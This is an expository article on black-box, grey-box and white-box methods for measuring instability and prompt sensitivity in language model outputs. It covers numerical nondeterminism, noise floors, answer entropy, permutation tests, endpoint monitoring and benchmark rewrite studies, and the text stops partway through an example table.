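# Black-Box and White-Box Methods for Measuring Instability in Language Model Outputs

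## What output instability is and what each level of access shows

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one small piece at a time. Its answer to a question can change when a user rewords the question, formats it differently or asks it again. Output instability is any such variation that the task does not call for. Prompt sensitivity is the part of that instability caused by changes to the prompt that should not affect the answer. Researchers measure both from outside the model, by comparing the texts it returns, and from inside, by reading or altering the numbers it computes to produce them.

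Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked two small open models for the torque produced by a force of 20 newtons acting at 60 degrees on a lever arm of 0.4 metres. The prompt also mentioned a wrench in an adjacent workshop, mechanically isolated from the lever, that produces its own torque. The four versions of the prompt differed only in the wrench's torque, which was 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 newton-metres. The correct answer is 6.928 newton-metres in every version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 8 every time, which is the result of leaving out the sine of the angle.

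So Llama's text was perfectly stable even though it was entirely wrong, which shows that a low instability score doesn't guarantee quality. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a user wants a car cleaned and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of seven open models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, although the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

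### Four sources of variation

Two answers can differ for quite different reasons, and anyone who lumps the reasons together will blame one for the work of another.

Random sampling is the most familiar source of instability. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) classes this as intentional randomness, since an operator chooses it and can switch it off. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11 to 34 percent of the variance in creative output to repeated sampling from one model on one prompt. People often want this variation when they are looking for ideas, but it would be a fault in the torque problem.

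Runs still differ numerically when sampling is off, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and software configuration. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures this effect directly.

Outputs can also vary with irrelevant changes to a prompt's wording or format. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared this effect with those of sampling and numerical noise in models that grade other models' responses. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across five runs of an identical prompt, kappa was 0.89 with sampling practically off and 0.39 with sampling at a common setting. They then turned sampling off again and reworded the instructions, asking whether a response is clear and easy to comprehend instead of whether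 it is "understandable". Kappa averaged 0.40 across the judging tasks in their main table, and their text gives a lower figure of 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same rewordings had a kappa of 0.80.

The figures 0.39 and 0.40 are nearly equal, though the repeated runs covered only 100 items per model. A researcher who tested rewordings with ordinary sampling switched on, and never repeated the original prompt, could have found about this much disagreement even if the wording had no effect. Judging the effect of a rewrite (a changed prompt that is meant to keep the correct answer) therefore requires a noise floor, which is the disagreement between repeated runs of an identical prompt. The torque example has no noise floor for its text outputs, because Mishra and colleagues record only one generation per version.

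A low noise floor does not imply low prompt sensitivity, either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that selected genes from experimental data. The selections were highly stable when either of two similar prompts was repeated, but they differed between the prompts. According to the paper, the two prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in the instructions.

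When a prompt's framing changes, the new wording may carry meaning. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases that included someone who wants to bring a small claim against a national chain. One version asks "Is this a courts question?" and another asks "This is not a courts question, correct?" In the printed example, the model answers yes to both, contradicting itself. A researcher who only compared the two replies would score them as stable. Scoring them correctly requires the distinction that *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) draws between edits that preserve the correct answer and edits, such as negation, that change it and should also change the output.

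*More or Less Wrong* (2025) distinguishes framing effects, which push answers in a particular direction, from general prompt sensitivity, which covers any kind of inconsistency. It is debatable whether framing effects are a defect. Psychologists have long noted that people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat", and many considered this a bias because the labels are logically equivalent. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe another interpretation, in which a speaker who says "75% lean" implies that beef is typically less lean than that, and the listener reasonably infers this. Sher and McKenzie (2006) had already stated the general condition in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. People can be faulted for choosing differently under two frames only if the speaker's choice of frame gives them no information relevant to the decision.

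A user who writes "this is not a courts question, correct?" also reveals a belief. If the story itself determines the category, a model that changes its answer to fit that belief has made a mistake. If the user asks how good or advisable something is, a different answer may reflect a reasonable reading of the request. Framing results are therefore good evidence of instability when something other than the wording determines the correct answer, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

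### From prompt to text

Most current language models are transformers, and understanding what each kind of observer can measure requires some knowledge of how transformers work. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how they usually process a prompt. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 3,584 numbers.

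Every layer contains several attention heads. For each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then mixes in information from them using those weights. Heads can therefore carry the wrench's 6.9 from the middle of the prompt to the end, where the model begins its answer.

After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z_i*, the probability is

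p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature. Suppose that the leading token's logit exceeds its rival's by 1. At a temperature of 1 the leader is about 2.7 times as likely as the rival, and at 0.5 about 7.4 times. As *T* approaches zero the leader takes all the probability. Greedy decoding does away with chance altogether and always picks the token with the highest score. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the procedure for the next one.

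The margin is the gap in logits between the model's first and second choices for the next token. The wider the margin, the more a rewording of the prompt can change the logits without changing the answer. When the margin is narrow, a small change is enough to switch the token, and because each token becomes input for the next, an early switch can change the rest of the answer.

A black-box method uses only prompts and the text that comes back. A grey-box method also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. A white-box method reads or alters activations (the hidden states and other intermediate values), gradients or weights (the fixed numbers that the model learned in training). *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) divides the field in this way, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*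 (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) count some activations as grey-box. The narrower definition of grey-box is more useful for work on instability because it separates information about the output from information about how the model arrived at it.

For Qwen and the version of the torque problem with the wrench at 6.9, the three observers see the following.

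| Stage | What it holds | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The problem as text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token vectors | One vector per token | No | No | Yes |
| Layers and attention heads | 28 layers of hidden states | No | No | Yes, and can alter them |
| Probabilities | Log-probability of the right answer: −55.6 | No | Yes, sometimes only for the top few tokens | Yes |
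| Text | "6.84 N.m" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A black-box observer would conclude that Qwen is unstable and Llama is not, but token probabilities show a shift in both models. When the wrench's torque changes from 3.5 to 6.9, which is close to the right answer, the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability falls by 10.03 in Qwen and by 2.00 in Llama, even though Llama's four replies are identical. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) similarly finds internal changes behind an unchanged answer when a template uses "ANSWER" instead of "Answer". Qwen's largest fall occurs in the version where its written answer, 6.84, is closest to correct, so the text and the token probabilities evidently measure different things.

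Even before the fall, Qwen's log-probability for the right answer was −45.5. The model gave that answer practically no chance, so the fall only changes the probability of an output that no user would ever see. The string that Mishra and colleagues score also spells the unit "N*m", while both models write "N.m", which may lower every value. This should affect comparisons between the four versions less, because the string is the same in all of them.

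In practice, a grey-box observer may not be able to read the probability of a very unlikely answer. Mishra and colleagues had the models' weights, so they could feed in the right answer and read its probability token by token. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some commercial interfaces return only the top few candidates at each step, perhaps five. A very improbable answer would probably not be among them. Providers have a reason to limit what they return, since, as Charnock and colleagues point out, token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

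### Access and breadth

How deeply researchers look into a model and how many models they study are separate choices, but studies that use only text tend to cover more models because nearly every model provides it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that the most powerful models can be reached only by query. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests do not depend on how a system works inside and show how it behaves in practice. Internal studies often require new work for each model. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to search for the informative range of layers in each of the two models they examined. They found it at layers 52 to 54 in Qwen3-32B and 38 to 45 in Gemma 4 31B.

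But the correlation is loose, and a study that uses model internals can cover more models than one that uses only text. Liu and Chu applied one internal measure to eleven open models from four series. They gave each model two prompts with the same meaning, measured the distance between the resulting hidden states, and multiplied it by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the hidden state. The method is easy to apply to new models because it doesn't require a search for special components. Subasic and colleagues, who used only text in their main comparison, covered five models. The number of models is a limited measure of coverage, however, because those five include GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release, while none of Liu and Chu's eleven exceeds four billion parameters.

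### What makes a measurement valid

Every method produces a number. How useful that number is depends on whether it reflects the model rather than the test, whether it predicts behaviour in other settings, and whether it identifies a cause.

If a rewrite changes the correct answer, a changed output is not evidence against the model. Mishra and colleagues check for this more strictly than most. For the torque problem, they use a symbolic algebra program to confirm that the formula for the answer contains the arm, the force and the angle but not the wrench. This proves only the algebra. They plan to check whether physicists also consider such details irrelevant, but have not yet done so. Hu and colleagues, who worked with ordinary prose, relied on an AI screen that passed 707 of 746 candidate rewrites, and they do not call those 707 certified equivalents.

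A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict some property of the prompt or the output. AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks cases. Here it is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem on which the model is sensitive than to a randomly chosen problem on which it is stable. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on layer 18 of Qwen to predict, before the model had produced any text, whether an irrelevant detail would lower the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.760 on problems left out of its training.

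The probe predicts behaviour on new problems of a familiar type, but its transfer to unfamiliar domains remains unproven. Of the held-out problems, 71 percent shared a cluster of templates with problems in the training set. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole domains of physics, the probe scored 0.750, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result with shuffled labels (p = 0.368).

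A reliable predictor may not be a cause, so researchers have to intervene to test for causation. Mishra and colleagues switched off four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen on 20 strongly affected problems and measured how much of the fall in log-probability disappeared, with 1.0 meaning all of it. The mean was 1.870, against 0.021 for random disturbances of equal size. This is strong evidence that the heads matter, though a value so far above 1.0 means the intervention reversed the effect rather than just removing it. A second test, which pushed the hidden states of stable problems along the probe's direction, was less decisive, as only 37 percent became sensitive even at twice the probe's scale. Switching off heads had no reliable effect at the sites they tried in Llama or in a larger model trained for reasoning.

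## Repeated runs of the same prompt

The simplest way to measure output instability is to send a model the same prompt several times and compare the replies. This black-box method doesn't require the researcher to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. But the results are harder to interpret, because sampling, rounding errors and unannounced changes to a commercial service can all produce the same kind of differences between replies.

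### Why identical prompts produce different text

A researcher can remove sampling by setting the temperature to zero, if the model supports it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting, but it has no effect. When the experimenter sent that model the same prompt twice at temperature zero, the two derivations differed token by token, though both reached the same correct answer. For models like these, repeated runs measure sampling and numerical error together.

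Numerical error comes from rounding. BF16, a common number format for running language models, stores only 7 binary digits after the leading 1, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show how the order of addition can change the result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In FP32, which stores 23 digits after the leading 1, both orders give the same result.

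A model computes an enormous number of such sums, and their order can change between runs. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab attribute this to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. They reject the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a language model contains no step that depends on which processor finishes first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still vary for the user, whose prompt lands in a different batch each time. Batch sizes rise and fall with the load on the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a new batch size changes how the software splits a long sum into blocks, which changes the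 rounding.

Servers take other shortcuts with the same effect. *Vosti* (2026) lists several, including processing a long prompt in chunks and reusing stored results from earlier requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the reuse of stored results by sending every request alone and in a fixed order, which rules out batching. Reuse still changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic.

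Rounding errors usually switch a token only when the margin is very narrow. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The first run's probabilities imply a gap of 0.125 between the two logits, which is the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits lay in that range, a single rounding step would explain the switch.

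Once two runs differ at one token, the model is continuing a different text in each. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt with greedy decoding in five batch settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply diverged from the stand-alone reply at token 58. It matched the stand-alone reply in batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. This shows that the batch setting can change a reply, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

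### How often greedy decoding diverges

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured how often replies diverged on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 setups, varying the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its replies to the MATH500 mathematics problems diverged on over 90 percent of examples in the 16-bit format BF16 and on 2.2 percent in the 32-bit format FP32.

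An example counts toward the 90 percent figure if any of its 12 replies differs from the others by even a single token, so the figure is not the chance that two given runs will differ. Accuracy on MATH500 varied much less, with a standard deviation across setups of 1.04 percentage points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. On AIME'24, a harder mathematics test, the standard deviation was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points.

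Reply length also varied. For a typical MATH500 problem, the standard deviation across setups was 2,774 tokens in BF16, compared with 53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning. Part of the difference comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. But longer replies also have more points where a near tie between candidate tokens can resolve differently, and Yuan and colleagues found that near ties were common in the reasoning models.

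Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit number format, which stores 10 binary digits after the leading 1. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three math and code benchmarks, 49 to 100 percent of prompts produced different replies in the two formats. The highest rates came from Qwen models that behave abnormally in BF16. Four models that behave more typically fell between 59 and 82 percent. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and longer ones would probably differ more often.

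Repeated runs within either format were bit-for-bit identical. A researcher who reran these prompts on one machine would have measured a noise floor of zero, but a colleague using the other format would still have failed to reproduce most of the replies. A noise floor therefore reflects only the conditions that vary between repeats.

Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual results change. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 27 percent in one format and 28 percent in the other, but nine problems went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. This may be close to a worst case, because Du and colleagues used a bare prompt without the chat format that the model expects, and the model's accuracy was low. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with its proper chat format and 66 percent accuracy, only 2 percent of problems changed. On a coding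 benchmark, Qwen's programs had the same pass-or-fail result in 97.6 percent of cases, although the text was identical in only 26.2 percent.

*Stochastic CHAOS* names these levels of agreement. Bitwise determinism requires identical output, distributional reproducibility requires the same spread of outputs over many runs, and semantic stability requires only the same meaning or result. Outputs in the coding benchmark had semantic stability but very little bitwise determinism.

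Running everything in FP32 nearly solves the numerical problem but doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in FP32, kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32. Engineers can also rewrite the software so that the order in which it adds numbers no longer depends on the batch. LMSYS did this for SGLang, an open program for serving models, although *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the published speed tests ran with the reuse of stored results switched off. Fixing the order makes one configuration repeatable, but BF16 and FP16 can still produce different outputs.

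### What token margins add

Comparing two diverging texts shows where they diverge but not how close the choice of token was. Du and colleagues recorded the margin between the scores of the two leading tokens on 100 mathematics problems for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The replies diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point of divergence. Where the replies agreed, the median margin at comparable points was about 5.9. The accumulated error in the hidden states was about the same size in both groups, so it could not explain why only some replies diverged.

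The condition for a switch is simple. Let *z(v)* be the logit of token *v* in one format, *Δz(v)* the change in that logit in the other format, and *v₁* the leading token. Leaving exact ties aside, the model chooses a different token if and only if some rival *v* satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

A rival token overtakes the leader only if its logit gains on the leader's by more than the margin between them. A typical logit in TinyLlama changed by about 0.026 between formats. A margin of 5.9 is more than a hundred times the resulting shifts in the margin, but in an exact tie either token can end up ahead.

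Du and colleagues tested whether near ties cause divergence. Whenever the margin fell below 0.001, they recomputed the last step, from hidden state to logits, in FP32. They did this on 30 of the divergent problems, and the two formats then agreed on 22 of them, raising exact agreement from 41 to 63 percent. On the other 29, the margin at the point of divergence was above the threshold, and the hidden states had drifted too far apart for recomputing the last step to help. Near ties therefore caused about half of TinyLlama's divergences. The recomputation stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 and above.

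Someone with access to token probabilities can identify the tokens most likely to change from a single run. Someone with only the text would need many runs, and even ten identical replies could come from either a wide margin between the two most likely tokens or a narrow one that happened not to be disturbed. However, the margin does not show whether a different token would change the answer. A reply that continues with "have" instead of "know" may well reach the same one.

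### The entropy of repeated answers

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, ignore differences in wording and compare only the final answers. They run a prompt several times with sampling on, extract the answer from each reply and calculate how widely the answers spread. If a share *p(a)* of the runs gives answer *a*, the entropy is

H = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

Five identical answers give an entropy of 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, a three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. The calculation doesn't require token probabilities or a correct answer for comparison.

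One study ran 130 prompts five times each on four commercial models (520 combinations of prompt and model) and took the majority answer as the model's answer. That answer was wrong in 9.5 percent of the 421 combinations where all five runs agreed (zero entropy) and in 61.6 percent of the 99 where there was any disagreement.

Disagreement between runs is thus a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In 40 of the 101 errors, all five answers were identical, as were Llama's four wrong answers to the torque problem. Five runs can also miss real variation, because a model that gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time will give it in all five runs 59 percent of the time.

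The AUROC for predicting errors from entropy differed by task. It was highest, at 0.963, on prompts with a formal rule, such as listing three colours in a certain data format. That figure somewhat overstates how well entropy predicts errors, because the "answer" on those prompts is whether the reply obeyed the rule, so the measure already contains a check for correctness. The values for arithmetic (0.680) and multiple-choice questions (0.656) are a better guide to what entropy can do alone. Open-ended replies require another step, such as grouping them by meaning, as a related measure called semantic entropy does.

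### Calculating the noise floor

Entropy describes how much a model's answers vary across runs of one prompt. Measuring the variation that a rewrite adds requires repeated runs of both versions. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80 percent of runs of prompt A and 60 percent of runs of rewrite B, and "no" otherwise.

| Two runs compared | How they can disagree | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
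| A and A | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 32% |
| B and B | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 48% |
| Average within a prompt (the noise floor) | (32% + 48%) / 2 | 40% |
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 44% |

A researcher who only compared A with B would report that rewording changes the answer 44 percent of the time. But 40 points of this would occur without any rewording, so the wording accounts for 4 points. This is the square of the difference between the two rates, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The same holds for any pair of rates *p* and *q*:

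[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the answers' shares.

The noise floor has to include repeats of both prompts. Repeating only A would give a floor of 32 percent, and the wording would appear to account for 12 points. Repeating only B would give a floor of 48 percent and an effect of minus 4 points, as though rewording had made the model more consistent. The researcher also has to do the calculation for each question separately and then average the results, because a model could answer "yes" to 80 percent of a benchmark under each wording, but to different questions.

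Squaring makes moderate effects look small. The rewrite in the example changed the rate of "yes" by 20 points, which a user might notice, but added only 4 points of disagreement. Reporting both the change in rate and the added disagreement is better.

Heavy noise can hide an effect almost completely. If a rewrite changes a certain "yes" to a certain "no", the excess disagreement is 100 points. If noise makes the model answer "yes" 60 percent of the time before the rewrite and 40 percent of the time after it, the excess is only 4 points. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had this problem in *JudgeSense*, which tested models that grade text. In a pilot, a wrongly set decoding parameter created enough noise to hide the whole effect. They now subtract each model's disagreement with itself, and they draw no conclusion where a model agrees with itself less than 90 percent of the time, which would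 rule out the noisy example above.

Measured noise floors vary widely. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) on tasks that require calls to software tools. At temperature zero, 0.7 to 2.7 percent of items changed result across reruns. Rewording the prompts produced standard deviations 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning them did, so rerun noise could explain very little of the effect of rewording.

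*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran every model three times in each condition before making any comparison. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Some of that thirteenfold spread is probably chance, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. *DecoyCount* therefore pools all 18 combinations of model and condition, and treats a difference of less than 1.93 points between single runs as no change.

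### Testing whether the excess is real

The rates of 80 and 60 percent in the worked example are true rates, which can only be estimated from a limited number of runs. The estimates for the two prompts will differ even if the wording has no effect. If both prompts produced "yes" 70 percent of the time, the squared difference between their estimated rates after ten runs each would still average 0.042, slightly more than the effect in the example.

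A permutation test checks whether an observed difference is larger than chance would produce. If the wording has no effect, the labels "A" and "B" on the replies are arbitrary, so shuffling them should make no systematic difference. The researcher pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one. If A gives 8 "yes" answers in ten runs and B gives 6, the p-value is about 0.63, which is no evidence of an effect. With 80 and 60 in a hundred runs each, it is about 0.003.

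*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends this to free text, where nearly every reply is unique. Its method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps.

1. Draw *k* replies to the original prompt and *k* replies to the rewrite.
2. Convert every reply into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. Calculate the similarity of each pair of replies within the original group, and of each pair made up of one original reply and one reply to the rewrite.
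3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed upper limit. The result serves as the size of the effect.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two groups, repeat the second and third steps *B* times, and calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles with at least the observed distance) / (1 + *B*).

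The test must shuffle the replies rather than their similarity scores. Each reply contributes to many pairs, so the scores are not independent, and shuffling them would make the test invalid. The shuffles reuse the same 2*k* replies, so they require no new calls to the model.

A small p-value means that the replies changed in a way that the embedding captures. A rewrite that makes the replies more varied can produce a small p-value even if the typical answer stays the same. A large p-value does not show that the two distributions are equal. The embedding may place two replies close together even though they differ in a detail that matters to the user, and the test may miss a real shift when there are few replies.

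An effect that stands out against repeated runs is not necessarily important, because its importance depends on the comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined targeted changes to prompts and found 14 effects that stood out against repeated runs of the original. When it used ordinary paraphrases as the baseline instead, 12 of the 14 were no longer significant. The paper cautions that the two tests also differ in their statistics and in how demanding they are, so the change of baseline may not fully explain the drop. Still, a researcher who claims that a particular detail matters should show that it matters more than an incidental rewording.

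### Monitoring deployed systems

The same tests can compare a commercial endpoint with itself at an earlier date. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts every few hours. Each round takes 800 short requests. The system converts the replies into vectors, and these form the endpoint's fingerprint. For each prompt it then calculates the energy distance between an old set of replies *X* and a new set *Y*:

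2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where the terms are average distances between pairs of replies, and *X′* and *Y′* are further replies from the same sets. This is the noise-floor calculation again. If different answers are a distance of 1 apart, the "yes" and "no" example gives 0.88 − 0.32 − 0.48 = 0.08, twice the excess of 0.04. A permutation test supplies a p-value for each new fingerprint, and the system declares a change once enough evidence has accumulated over successive rounds.

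Leshin and colleagues validated the system by deliberately changing a model on their own server. The monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed number format at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They describe the validation only briefly and don't report a long-run rate of false alarms.

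They then monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open model that several companies serve under the same name. In November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version triggered a change event. Other audits also find that endpoints offering a model under the same name can behave differently. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Model Equality Testing, compared 31 commercial Llama endpoints with reference versions and flagged 11. It also describes an audit of companies that resell access to leading models, in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check.

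Frequent monitoring has to be cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions a project that ran a standard benchmark on five commercial models every day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The paper's own method searches for prompts on which several next tokens are almost tied, since even a slight change to the model will then alter the output. The same near ties also make greedy decoding unrepeatable, so the method has to allow for ordinary hardware noise.

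An outsider who detects a change usually cannot identify its cause. New weights, a compressed number format, different serving software, new hardware or an altered hidden instruction can each shift the distribution of replies. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail explained that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI returns an identifier meant to help users track changes to its systems, but users have to rely on the company to update it.

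An outsider may not be able to tell whether anything changed at a particular moment. A provider that spreads requests over different machines can produce varying fingerprints without updating its model, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to distinguish a change event from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. DeepInfra's record fits either description. The energy distance also has no direction, so a large value could reflect an improvement, a decline or a harmless change of style.

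## Reworded prompts compared across many models

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. To find out how much rewording adds, and for which models and tasks, researchers give many models several versions of the same questions and compare the scores. The models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why one is more stable than another.

### How a study works

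The usual procedure has five steps. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, carried them out in this way:

1. Choose the questions. They used eight public benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. Generate the rewrites. Software added typos, split words, or padded the prompt with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks. GPT-4o wrote paraphrases.
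3. Run every model on every version. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.
4. Score each reply against an answer key, which stays the same for all versions of a question.
5. Combine the scores into a measure of sensitivity for each model, benchmark or type of rewrite.

The number of rewrites depends on how researchers make them, and combining a few simple choices can produce thousands. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) used 13 versions of the instruction, six ways of labelling the answer options, seven ways of separating them and six ways of ordering them, with either five worked examples or none. Together, these choices give 6,552 versions of every question. For 7,800 questions, that makes about 51 million prompts for each of five open models, or more than 250 million outputs in total.

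Automatic rewriting can change a question's meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaced medical terms with the candidate synonyms whose embeddings were most similar. In one example, "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, became "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

Romanou and colleagues had an AI judge check 2,400 of their riskiest rewrites, and it flagged only five as damaging information needed for the answer. The rewritten questions may still be harder than the originals. By default, their software selects each word for typos with a probability of 0.5, and a human reader might also make more mistakes on such a text.

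### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose a study puts *N* questions to a model in *K* versions each. Let *s_ij* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in version *j*, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy of version *j*, written *A_j*, is the average of *s_ij* over all questions. Two common measures compare these accuracies:

spread = max_j A_j − min_j A_j

standard deviation = √[(1/K) Σ_j (A_j − Ā)²]

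where *Ā* is the mean accuracy over all versions. The spread can only grow as a researcher adds versions, so a spread over five rewrites is not comparable with one over 6,552. The standard deviation has no such tendency, but it can make a single disastrous wording look harmless.

Other measures compare the versions question by question. Answer consistency is the share of pairs of versions to which the model gives the same answer. If *a_ij* is its answer to question *i* in version *j*, then

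answer consistency_i = [2 / K(K − 1)] Σ_{j<k} 1[a_ij = a_ik]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. This requires no answer key, and it registers a change from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy does not.

PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), is the average discrepancy between a model's responses to different versions of the same question. Applied to the scores *s_ij*, it can be written as

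PSS = (1/N) Σ_i [2 / K(K − 1)] Σ_{j<k} |s_ij − s_ik|

For right-or-wrong scores, this is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question differ in whether the model gets it right.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into *C* classes. Let *p(y|x)* be the share of rewrites for which the model puts text *x* in class *y*. Sensitivity is the same entropy *H* that Arana and colleagues calculate for repeated runs, here taken over the rewrites and divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1:

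S(x) = H(x) / ln C

Their consistency compares two different texts, *x* and *x′*, that belong to the same class:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

It is high when rewording the prompt spreads the model's answers over the classes in the same way for both texts. Despite the name, it does not measure whether the model gives one text the same answer each time.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose that two templates put the same four yes-or-no questions to a model.

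| Question | Correct answer | Answer with template 1 | Answer with template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |

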